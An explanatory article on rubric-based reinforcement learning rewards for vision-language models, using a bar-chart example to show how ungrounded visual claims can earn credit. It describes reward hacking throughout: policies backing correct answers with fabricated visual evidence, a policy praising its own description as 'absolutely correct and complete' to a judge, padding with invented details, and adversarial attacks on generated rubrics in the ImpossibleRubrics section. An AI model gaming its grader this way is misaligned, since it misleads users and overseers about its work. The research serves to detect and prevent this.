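# Rubric-based rewards for multimodal models and the problem of plausible but ungrounded visual claims

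## Rubric rewards and ungrounded visual claims

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. After training a model on large collections of images and text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward can come from a rubric, which is a list of written criteria for a good answer, usually weighted and specific to one question. A second model, the grader, decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

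A visual claim is a statement in an answer about what an image shows. It is ungrounded if the image does not support it, even if it sounds plausible. Some rubric graders never receive the image, and those that do can misread it, so they may reward ungrounded claims. Training then makes the model more likely to write similar claims.

### How rewards change the model

Suppose a bar chart shows 12 for Q1, 19 for Q2, 15 for Q3 and 21 for Q4, and the question is which quarter rose most over the previous one. The correct answer is Q2, which rose by 7. Q3 fell by 4, and Q4 is the tallest bar but rose by only 6.

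The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes several answers to this question. They differ because the policy draws each word partly at random. A widely used algorithm for learning from such a group is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in text. If the n answers to one question receive rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of answer i is

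Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An answer that scores above the group's average has a positive advantage, and GRPO makes its words likelier. An answer below the average has a negative advantage and becomes less likely. Clipping limits the effect of any single update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. The older algorithm from which GRPO descends needed an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average for that purpose and saves the memory. Implementations vary in detail, and *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the size of the group, the diversity of its rewards and the convention for computing the standard deviation.

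GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group, so training can reinforce a poor answer if its reward is above the group's average. The basic version of GRPO also gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so a false sentence in an above-average answer becomes more likely along with the true sentences around it.

### What a final-answer reward leaves out

The simplest reward checks only the final answer against a known solution. Training with this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek rewarded a text model for correct final answers and a prescribed format, without constraining the content of its reasoning. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek left learned reward models out of this training because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which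 a policy raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. A rule that compares the final answer with a known solution, such as "Q2", is much harder to exploit.

With images, though, the rule checks very little of what the policy has to do. A policy can arrive at "Q2" by reading the bars correctly, by misreading them in a way that doesn't change the answer, or by guessing. According to *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), a final-answer reward lets a model reach correct answers through spurious correlations or language priors (regularities learned from text) and doesn't tie its perception to checkable evidence.

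*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two solutions to a puzzle about a telescopic door made of rhombuses, both ending in the correct count of 20. One derives the number step by step. The other reaches 20, halves it to 10 for a bad reason, adds 1, and then states that the correct number should be 20. Both receive the same reward. In an example from *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model bases its solution on a right triangle that does not exist in the figure and still reaches the right answer. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that earned a high reward on a chart problem for a correct answer supported with fabricated visual evidence.

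Xiao and colleagues examined errors that two models still made after final-answer training, and attributed between 68% and 78% of them to misperception, depending on the model and the benchmark. They also compared each model's perception before and after training on 50 problems and found no significant difference. This second result is weak because only six problems per model showed any difference, and the test could have reached the usual significance threshold only if all six had changed in the same direction. It rules out a large improvement in perception but little else.

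*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) reports a larger measurement, using 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Final-answer training raised average accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were correct and also followed from the model's reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly all the apparent gain therefore came from correct answers that the reasoning did not justify. The check compared the reasoning with the answer, not with the image, so reasoning that misread the image but consistently supported the answer would have passed. The figures therefore do not directly measure visual accuracy.

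*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the role of the image more directly by replacing every training image in a set of geometry problems with a uniform gray canvas. When tested with real images, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way still showed about half of the improvement that normal training produces, and a 7-billion-parameter model showed nearly four fifths. On those problems, the models could therefore learn much of what the reward taught without seeing the pictures.

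### Rubrics as the reward

Rubrics were first used in reinforcement learning for text, and for a different purpose. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a fixed set of written principles guided a model's feedback on answers. In July 2025, two papers turned these principles into lists written for each prompt.

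Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, worked on medical and scientific questions, about 20,000 of each, where a good answer has many parts and no simple match can settle whether it is right. A strong language model read a reference answer to each question and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria from it. During GRPO training another model judged the policy's answers against them. In the basic form of the reward, the grader gives each criterion j a verdict sⱼ, equal to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

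R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria and wⱼ is the weight of each. A final-answer reward is the special case with a single criterion, "the answer matches the known solution". In the study's best variant, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of computing the sum. This variant beat a grader that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10, by up to 31% in relative terms on a benchmark of clinical conversations and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Its margin was small over a grader that could consult a reference answer, which suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from information the rubric takes from the reference.

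*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applied a similar idea to following instructions. Its method turns each instruction into yes-or-no questions weighted by importance and takes the weighted average of the scores. The policy then learns from pairs of better and worse answers through direct preference optimization instead of GRPO. Performance improved on all five benchmarks. In initial experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a universal criterion to every checklist to discourage this. They designed their checklists on the premise that crediting a bad answer often harms training more than failing to credit a good one.

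Rubrics are attractive for image questions because, as *Genesis* (2026) argues, they can separate an answer that is correct but badly reasoned from one that is complete and well grounded. *AutoRubric*, an early attempt, builds its rubrics from the steps that recur across several of the policy's own correct solutions, and its reward combines the rubric score with final-answer correctness. Datasets have grown quickly since. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,000 image tasks with 84,403 criteria, of which visual perception is the largest category at 32.4%.

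A rubric for the bar chart might give weight 1 each to "Q1 is 12", "Q2 is 19" and "Q4 is 21", and weight 2 to "Q2 rose most", for a total of 5. Suppose the policy writes the four answers below and the grader makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Final-answer reward | Advantage | Rubric score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads Q1, Q2 and Q4 correctly, concludes Q2 | 1 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +1.63 |
| Reads the same bars correctly, concludes Q4 because it is tallest | 0 | −1.00 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
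| Gives 10, 20 and 22 for those bars, concludes Q2 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.4 | −0.82 |
| Misreads only Q2, as 14, and concludes Q4 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.4 | −0.82 |

Training with the final-answer reward reinforces the answer with three false readings as strongly as the fully correct one, while training with the rubric makes the flawed answer less likely. This is the argument for using rubrics in visual training, and it holds as long as the verdicts are correct and the criteria cover what matters.

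A criterion affects the advantage only when answers in the group differ on it. If all four answers had given Q1 as 12, that criterion would have added the same amount to every score and had no effect on the advantage. Tyagi and colleagues found that this was true of roughly half of all criteria for policies that had not yet trained on the rubrics, because either every sampled answer met them or none did.

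The rubric also puts a model back inside the reward, which DeepSeek had avoided. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues give their text grader supporting material that the policy never sees, so the grader has more information than the policy. In visual training, the policy often has more information than the grader. In *AutoRubric*, for example, the policy sees the image, while the grader reads only the answer and the criteria. Jia and colleagues present this as a way to save computation, since the criteria already spell out what to look for.

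### Plausible, accurate and image-dependent

Discussions of visual grounding often run together three properties that can come apart.

A claim is plausible if it fits what a reader would expect without looking at the image. If the bars show a shop's sales, the false claim "Q4 rose most" is still plausible, because many shops sell most at the end of the year.

A claim is accurate if it matches the picture. "Q2 is 19" is accurate because the second bar stands at 19. Only some sentences in an answer can be tested this way. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's reasoning into perception steps, which report something from the image, and reasoning steps, which build on earlier reports, and it applies visual faithfulness only to the perception steps. In the chart rubric, the three bar values are perception and "Q2 rose most" is an inference from them.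 A policy can misread the bars and still make the right inference, and it can also draw the wrong conclusion after reading every bar correctly.

An answer is image-dependent if it would change when the relevant part of the image changes. Ye and colleagues test this with twin scenes. In one pair, the policy must give the x-coordinate of the lowest point on a plot. The point lies at (−1, −1) in the first scene and (6, −1) in the second, and nothing else differs, so the correct answer changes from −1 to 6. A policy earns credit for the pair only if it answers both correctly, so one that always gives the same answer regardless of the image earns none. Lowering Q2 from 19 to 13 would create a similar twin for the bar chart, with the largest rise moving to Q4.

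A lucky guess is accurate without being image-dependent. Only three of the quarters in the chart have an earlier quarter to compare with, so a policy that picks one of them without using the image will be right a third of the time, and the words "Q2 rose most" don't reveal that it guessed. An answer can also depend on the image and be wrong, as when a policy consistently reads each bar one gridline too high. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) illustrates a related contrast between a model that ignores the relevant region and guesses, and one that attends to the right region but writes an explanation that conflicts with it.

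A rubric can test accuracy if its criteria are correct and the grader applies them properly, but it cannot establish image dependence from a single answer, because that depends on what the policy would have written about a different picture. Asking for intermediate values makes it less likely that a policy will answer correctly without using the image, since guessing 12, 19 and 21 is far harder than guessing a quarter. It can still happen, for instance when the wording of the question gives the numbers away.

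### Where a false claim can earn credit

When a policy's rubric score rises during training, its answers may be describing images more accurately, or they may contain more claims that the grader accepts but the image doesn't support. The central question is how to tell these apart and make the first more likely. A false claim can earn credit at four steps: when the criteria are written, when the answer is graded, when the verdicts are combined into one number, and when the policy is trained.

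The chart rubric has no criterion for Q3, so an answer that gives Q3 as 17 can still score full marks. Grading adds other errors. If the criterion said only "reads Q2 correctly", a grader without the chart could not tell whether 20 or 19 was right, and even if the criterion stated the number, a lenient grader might accept "about 20". *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats omissions from the rubric and grading errors as separate problems, because a policy can exploit what the rubric leaves out even when the grader applies every listed criterion correctly.

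When the verdicts are combined into one score, a detected error can lower the reward only slightly. An answer that gives Q2 as 20 but gets everything else right scores 4 out of 5, or 0.8. Yet one unsupported chart value can undermine an otherwise plausible response, as Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *V-Rubrics*. If the average score in the group is 0.6, this answer has a positive advantage, and basic GRPO raises the probability of all its words, including "Q2 is 20".

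## How visual checklists are written and what they leave out

Writing criteria for tens of thousands of images by hand is expensive. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that commercial annotation costs roughly $5 to $10 for one detailed image description, and it considers coherent criteria harder to write than descriptions. Researchers therefore have language models write the rubrics, but those models need correct information about the image. *AutoRubric* gets it from the policy's own successful answers, while *RubiCap* gets it from a committee of other models that describe the image.

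### Checkpoints from the policy's own solutions

Jia and colleagues start from 38,870 image questions with known answers. They train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. To get more correct solutions, they first train a copy for one pass through the data with an ordinary final-answer reward. This copy writes eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers discard those with a wrong final answer. If more than three remain, a text-only language model, gpt-oss-120b, compares them and lists the steps they share. The idea is that a step found in many correct solutions is probably necessary, while one that appears only occasionally is more likely to be superfluous or wrong.

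The rubric writer receives the question, the correct answer and the solutions, but not the image. Its instructions are to recheck the arithmetic, leave out wrong calculations even if several solutions contain them, and return nothing if the solutions contradict each other too much. Each rubric has 3.47 checkpoints on average, written as full sentences that can include specific numbers and equations. This produced rubrics for 26,144 problems, 67% of the total. The policy trained on the remaining problems with the final-answer reward alone. These include every problem with three or fewer correct solutions, so the problems that are hardest for the policy, where it may well be misreading the image, have no rubric.

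A smaller text-only model, gpt-oss-20b, does the grading. It reads the problem, the solution and the criteria, and marks each criterion as satisfied or not. It accepts equivalent formulas but must be strict about the names of geometric objects, and it credits a calculation only if the solution states it explicitly. The reward is

r = λ · r_answer + (1 − λ) · r_rubric

where r_answer is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, r_rubric is the share of criteria satisfied, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Training uses GRPO with eight solutions per problem and runs for four passes through the data. The grader makes each training step about 40% slower.

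Jia and colleagues report two averages over five benchmarks of multimodal reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 45.2% |
| Final-answer reward | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| Final-answer reward plus a grader without problem-specific criteria | 53.1% | 49.4% |
| AutoRubric | 55.3% | 53.2% |

The main measure of faithfulness is strict accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the reasoning reaches the same conclusion as the boxed final answer. A language model reads each solution and judges whether the two match. The researchers checked 100 of these verdicts by hand and found that the model caught over 85% of the mismatches and that over 90% of those it reported were real. In a second test, GPT-4o scored the reasoning for unexplained jumps, calculation errors and logical gaps, and AutoRubric again did better than final-answer training.

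Like the consistency check in *Prioritizing the Best*, neither test compares a solution with the image. The results are good evidence that the rubrics made answers follow from the reasoning more often, but they don't show whether the policy describes images more accurately.

The evidence on the quality of the rubrics is also indirect. Two graduate students rated 100 rubric sets for relevance and correctness, giving an average of 4.18 out of 5. This average is a weak measure of how many individual criteria are false, since a set with one false criterion out of four could still earn a 4.

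### Criteria from a committee's descriptions

*RubiCap* applies rubrics to detailed image description, a task with no known answer to check against. Five vision-language models, which Huang and colleagues call teachers, each describe the image: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and three open models. The policy also writes a description. Gemini 2.5 Pro then receives the image and all six descriptions, with the teachers' names removed, and writes the rubric in three steps.

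1. It collects the objects, attributes, relationships and interpretations on which at least three of the five teachers agree, and treats these as true.
2. It compares the policy's description with this consensus and notes only what the policy missed or got wrong.
3. It turns each shortcoming into a pass-or-fail criterion. The weight is 3 for a critical failure, such as a wrong main subject or a major hallucination, 2 for an important gap and 1 for a minor one.

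For a picture of a decorated cake, one criterion requires the description to include the inscription, "24 CARROT CAKE". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters, grades each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the description meets. Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train policies with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, with four descriptions per image and a single pass through about 50,000 images. They did this on two datasets. For one dataset, the teachers' descriptions and the rubrics cost about $628 in proprietary model fees, or 1.3 cents per image.

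The main measure is CapArena, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 is given an image and picks the better of two descriptions. The 7-billion-parameter policy won 70.8% of comparisons against its untrained version after training on one dataset and 64.4% after training on the other. Against descriptions by human experts, its win rate rose from 54.0% before training to 67.4%. A different reward failed with a 3-billion-parameter policy. A model that could see the image rated each description from 0 to 10 against a reference, and the policy learned to write that its description was "absolutely correct and complete" instead of describing the picture. Its win rate against the untrained model fell to 7.8%.

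Further experiments with the 3-billion-parameter policy varied one part of the method at a time. With one, three and five teachers, the win rate against the untrained model was 58.2%, 65.2% and 67.6%. The final configuration scored between 66.4% and 69.0% across the experiments, so the gain from three teachers to five may be noise, but the gain from one to three probably isn't. Replacing the text-only grader with an image-seeing one ten times its size made almost no difference (68.4% against 68.6%). Using the same four general criteria for every image gave a win rate of only 55.6%, even though the grader saw the image. But those criteria covered clarity, conciseness, self-praise and coherence, so the comparison does not test general criteria about accuracy.

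Huang and colleagues measured hallucination in a separate ranking, in which GPT-5.4 saw the image and scored five descriptions for accuracy, completeness, clarity and hallucination. It was instructed to count even plausible but unverifiable claims as mild hallucination. The 7-billion-parameter policy had the lowest hallucination penalty, ahead of models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Three other judges, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also ranked it first most often. These rankings are closer to a measure of visual accuracy than AutoRubric's measure is, because the judges saw the image. But the judges assessed each description as a whole instead of checking its claims one by one. GPT-5 was also on the committee, so any misreading it contributed to the criteria could reappear in its verdicts. Human annotators preferred the policy's descriptions to those of the 72-billion-parameter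 model in 61% of direct comparisons, but they recorded only their preference, not how many false claims each description contained.

### When the sources share a misreading

Both methods rely on agreement to remove errors, so they filter out a mistake that only one solution or teacher makes but not one that most of them share.

In the bar chart from the previous section, Q1 is 12 and Q2 is 19. If the policy habitually reads Q1 as 10, its solutions will put the rise to Q2 at 9 instead of 7. They will still conclude correctly that Q2 rose most, so they will pass AutoRubric's check of the final answer. Rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the error either, since 19 − 10 = 9. The rubric writer cannot see the chart, so it may write the criterion "Q1 is 10". With the weights used earlier, an answer that repeats the misreading would then score 5 out of 5, while one that reads every bar correctly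 would score 4, so training would reinforce the misreading.

RubiCap is less exposed to this problem because its rubric writer sees the image and the teachers are different models. Even so, the writer's instructions define the majority view as the truth. How much protection a majority gives depends on whether the teachers err independently. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of making a particular misreading. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three make it is

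10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9%

If the teachers always err together, it is 10%, and the committee is no better than a single model. The actual figure is probably somewhere in between. Two of the teachers are Qwen models, as is the policy, and two are Google models, one of which also writes the rubrics. Huang and colleagues report how committee size affects win rates, but not how many criteria are false.

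A majority rule also excludes true details. If only two teachers detect a small label, it cannot become a criterion, even though a policy most needs a reward for details like this.

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter procedure to build a benchmark of 1,038 images for evaluation, not training. Three leading models describe each image, then rank and rewrite the descriptions for up to two rounds. The researchers discard the image unless all three models settle on the same description, and human experts verify the remaining descriptions. The experts can catch an error that all three models share, but their check is meant to be light and the descriptions average 770 words. Discarding the images on which the models disagree also probably removes some of the hardest ones.

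### Claims that no criterion mentions

A rubric can also fail when all its criteria are true. An answer meets a presence criterion by including something, such as "Q2 is 19", and an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as a false statement. AutoRubric's checkpoints are presence criteria, since each is a step the solution must contain. Many of RubiCap's criteria are too, because they name details the policy left out, although some may target a hallucination in the policy's first description.

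A list of presence criteria measures coverage, meaning how many expected facts an answer includes. It doesn't measure claim precision, the share of an answer's visual claims that are correct. Unlisted claims, which are those no criterion mentions, don't affect the score whether they are true or false.

The chart rubric gives weight 1 to each of three bar values and weight 2 to "Q2 rose most". Suppose one answer makes exactly these four claims. A second makes the same four and adds three invented details: a legend entry for "online sales", a target line at 18, and a footnote that the Q4 figure is provisional. A third leaves out Q1 but gets everything else right. A grader that makes no mistakes would give the following scores.

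| Answer | Rubric score | Correct visual claims | Claim precision | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four listed claims | 5/5 | 4 of 4 | 100% | +0.71 |
| The four listed claims and three inventions | 5/5 | 4 of 7 | 57% | +0.71 |
| Three listed claims, Q1 left out | 4/5 | 3 of 3 | 100% | −1.41 |

The second answer gets full marks although three of its seven claims are false. If GRPO compares these three answers as a group, it makes the invented legend, target line and footnote more likely and the shorter, entirely accurate answer less likely.

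Presence criteria also give the policy a reason to write more, because an extra guess raises the score if it matches a criterion and doesn't lower it otherwise. Jia and colleagues did find that AutoRubric's answers were consistently longer than those from final-answer training. They attribute this to fuller reasoning, which is plausible, but padding would also make the answers longer.

RubiCap offers some evidence that its 7-billion-parameter policy learned to choose more useful content, not just to write more. One test limited descriptions to 100 words and scored them by whether a text-only model could answer multiple-choice questions about the image from the description alone. The policy improved on its untrained version by 12%. The test still rewards coverage, though, since a false claim lowers the score only if one of the questions depends on it.

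RubiCap's rubrics can also miss errors that the policy starts making during training, because they are written once, beforehand, and focus on the policy's shortcomings at that point. If the policy's first description of the chart gave Q1 correctly, the rubric will not mention Q1, and the policy can later start to misread that bar without losing any reward. There is still a good reason to drop criteria the policy already satisfies, since criteria that every answer meets have no effect on the advantage. Rubrics written this way also gave the highest win rate of the three versions that Huang and colleagues tried.

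### Warnings and prohibitions

The most direct fix is to add absence criteria for errors the rubric writer expects. Tian and colleagues include such "pitfall" items for common hallucinations and reasoning traps. Wei and colleagues take the errors from real answers instead of prompting a model to list likely ones. They collect descriptions from a range of models, compare them with the verified description, and turn frequent mistakes into Easy-Wrong criteria. These make up 6,665 of the benchmark's 10,718 criteria and cover details that models often omit, misread or invent.

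Warnings like these catch only the errors they name. Suppose we add three absence criteria to the chart rubric, each with weight 1, for not mentioning an online-sales legend, a target line and a provisional figure. The total weight is now 8, and the answer with those three inventions drops from full marks to 5/8. An answer that instead invents a trend arrow, a data source and a second axis still scores 8/8, with the same claim precision of 57%. Collecting errors from real models helps because it covers the inventions they make most often, but a policy changes during training and may start making new ones.

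Absence criteria also reward answers that say nothing. An answer that says nothing about the chart meets all three absence criteria and scores 3/8, while one that reads two bars correctly, gets the third bar and the conclusion wrong, and includes all three invented details scores 2/8. A rubric therefore also needs presence criteria, with enough weight to make attempting the question worthwhile.

A broader fix is to add a single criterion that forbids unsupported claims, such as "makes no claim about the chart that the chart does not support". In principle this covers every invented claim, but the grader can apply it only if it knows what the chart supports. A grader that sees only the text can't distinguish a true claim that the checklist omits, such as "Q3 is 15", from a false one, such as "the target line is at 18". It can pass both, which leaves the false claim unpenalized, or fail both,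 which penalizes the policy for a correct observation.

Under Huang and colleagues' grading instructions, the grader must consider only the criterion in front of it, but must also fail a description that "hallucinates details not found in the rule". A text-only grader cannot tell which of the additional details are hallucinations. One option is to give it a full written account of the image, as Wei and colleagues try to do with their verified descriptions. Another is to check every claim in an answer against the image itself, which requires more than a checklist of expected facts.

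### Generated rubrics under attack

The omissions above let false claims go unpenalized. A badly written criterion can be worse, because a response may have to make a false claim to satisfy it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens in text-only tasks that no honest answer can complete as requested.

The benchmark has 169 such tasks. Each has a small packet of documents and a question that pushes toward a conclusion the documents don't support. Each also has a certificate, which records why the conclusion is unsupported and which claims an honest answer may and may not make. The test has four steps.

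1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, honest or not.
3. A grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and a prepared honest answer against the rubric.
4. A verifier, again Claude Opus 5, checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

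The attack counts as successful if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and violates the certificate. In one task, the question asked for a single exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. A Claude Sonnet model wrote the rubric, which gave full credit on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, even though a lack of trials does not show that the drug has no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents provide no such probability, scored 36.

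Across the 150 tasks that Qin and colleagues used to compare eleven rubric-writing models, attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of each model's rubrics. On 45 hard tasks, which they selected because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them, the rates were 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that rewards decisive, well-cited answers and penalises hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can help an attacker by spelling out which unsupported claim to make. The four best models beat the generic rubric, so specific criteria need not have this effect.

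They also tried a one-line warning telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming. With the warning, the success rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. With 45 tasks and one rubric per task, only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 is statistically significant, and it would not be after correction for three comparisons. A general warning may help, but many rubrics remained exploitable.

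Rubrics built directly from the certificates did far better. They reward the required honest behaviour and give zero for any claim the certificate prohibits. None of the 45 attempted attacks succeeded, though this partly follows from the test's design, because the verifier used the same certificates to decide what counted as a violation. The result still suggests that prohibitions work well when the rubric writer has a reliable written account of what the evidence supports. Someone would first have to produce that account for an image.

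The percentages depend heavily on the verifier. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed, changed only the model that checked for violations, and got success rates of 33%, 76% and 67%. The attacker also makes this a harsh test, since a policy in training isn't trained to deceive the grader. In a smaller experiment without an attacker, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. The answer with the highest rubric score was honest in 13 tasks, and in the other five the model wrote no honest answers. The rubrics were therefore useful for choosing among ordinary answers. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show what happens when a policy spends thousands of steps raising its score.

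A chart question can also lead to an unsupported claim. If a user asks by how much Q4 missed its target and the chart shows no target, a rubric writer that accepts the premise may add the criterion "states the target for Q4", which an answer can meet only by making up a target.

### Repairing a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks to improve rubrics as well as test them. Its method, RubricArmor, is also for text-only tasks. One example in the paper is a text version of the unlisted claim. An answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it earns full reward because the rubric checks only the name of the capital.

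The method starts with a rubric that a language model writes from the question. In each round, an attacker tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and identifies the defect. The grader confirms that the answer gets full marks. A separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and does substantial harm. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model agrees that the revision kept the other valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

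Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the question gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the strongest existing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing a flawed answer, accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with no repair. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one group of tests, so most of the improvement came from rewriting criteria rather than adding more.

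They then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 user questions. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. For the smallest policy, the win rate on a benchmark that corrects for answer length rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the strongest alternative. The results show that the repaired rubrics were better training rewards, but they measure general answer quality, not how many false claims the policies made.

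The procedure is not specific to text, but on images it would need a judge that can confirm visual defects. For the bar chart, the attacker might write the answer with the invented target line, and a judge that sees the chart could confirm that the line does not exist. If the judge misread a gridline as a target, it would reject the attack, and the gap in the rubric would remain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can carry over into the revised rubric.

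The wording of the new criterion also matters. A text-only grader can apply "does not mention a target line", but that criterion still lets the policy invent a footnote. The broader criterion "describes only what the chart shows" rules out the footnote too, but only a grader with reliable information about the whole chart can enforce it.

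## Graders that do not see the image

Many multimodal rubric rewards use a text-only grader, which compares the answer with visual facts that people or models wrote down before training. Tian and colleagues withhold the image even though their grader is a vision-language model that could process it. Researchers who favour grading without the image see it as a safeguard as well as a way to save computation.

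### Reasons for withholding the image

Rubric training needs a very large number of verdicts. AutoRubric's training run, for example, produced about 837,000 solutions to grade. The time this takes depends heavily on the grader. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two graders on text tasks: an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts, and a probe, which is a small classifier attached to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The larger grader took 10.7 times as long, and the policy trained with it ended with a lower rubric score (0.594 against 0.643). Withholding the image saves time because it shortens every grading request and allows the use of small models without vision.

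A grader that sees the image may misread it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 522 questions about images and videos that people find easy, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. Each question has a human-written reference answer and criteria that a grader can check against that answer. The grader, Claude Opus 5, does not receive the image or video, so it cannot replace the reference with its own interpretation. When Claude Opus 5 took the test with the images and videos, it answered 30.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.1% for people, so its own interpretation would be a much worse standard than the written reference.

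*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) applies a similar rule to requests whose answers may need text, images, audio or video. Its criteria are meant to let a grader judge each output without the question, outside knowledge or the other outputs. If a user asks how to pronounce "crochet", for instance, the criterion gives the pronunciation, "kroh-SHAY". The rule covers only how criteria are written. The benchmark's grader is not text-only, and it still receives the request and any attached files as context.

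*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different concern, which is that a grader that sees the image may work out the answer itself and then credit it to a response that never gave it. If a response discusses the bars of the chart at length but never names a quarter, a grader with the chart can tell that the answer is Q2 and may read that conclusion into the response. A grader without the chart has less information from which to work out the answer.

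### Perception-R1's list of visual facts

Perception-R1 (Xiao et al., 2025) is an early form of this reward. It adds a checklist of visual facts to an ordinary final-answer reward. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve 2,101 geometry problems and kept the 1,442 it answered correctly. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then extracted visual facts from each solution, such as "GE = 10". Of the 99 facts the researchers classified, 81 could be obtained only from the image. The other 18 came from the problem's text or required some reasoning.

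During training, the same text-only model reads each response and gives every fact j a verdict oⱼ, which is 1 if the response includes the fact and 0 if it does not. The visual reward is the share of the m facts that the response includes:

r_visual = (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₘ) / m

The total reward is

r = 0.1 · r_format + 0.9 · r_answer + 0.7 · r_visual + r_repetition

where r_format and r_answer are 1 for the required layout and a correct final answer, and r_repetition is a penalty for repeated phrases. Apart from that penalty, a correctly formatted response with every visual fact and the wrong conclusion earns 0.8. One with the right conclusion and none of the facts earns 1.0.

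Xiao and colleagues added the penalty because the visual reward made the policy repeat itself, which harmed its reasoning. The policy may have done this because the reward only counts what a response includes. Restating a fact doesn't lower the reward, and it might raise it if the grader missed the fact the first time.

The following averages, calculated from the published results on eight benchmarks, separate the effects of the two additions.

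| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final-answer reward | 50.6% |
| With the repetition penalty only | 51.7% |
| With the visual reward only | 51.6% |
| Perception-R1 (both) | 53.0% |

Perception-R1 gains 2.4 points over the final-answer reward, but the repetition penalty alone accounts for about 1.0 of them. About 1.4 points is a fairer estimate of the visual facts' contribution.

To test perception more directly, the researchers returned to the 50 problems on which final-answer training had made no significant difference, and again had people check whether the model misread anything essential to the solution. The untrained model read 22 of the 50 diagrams correctly, the model with final-answer training read 24, and Perception-R1 read 30. Compared with the untrained model, Perception-R1 did better on 10 problems and worse on 2. That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04),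 though 50 geometry problems are a small sample. This is better evidence of visual accuracy than a benchmark score, because annotators compared the model's descriptions with the diagrams. But they counted only errors that mattered to the solution, so they would not have recorded an invented detail elsewhere in the response.

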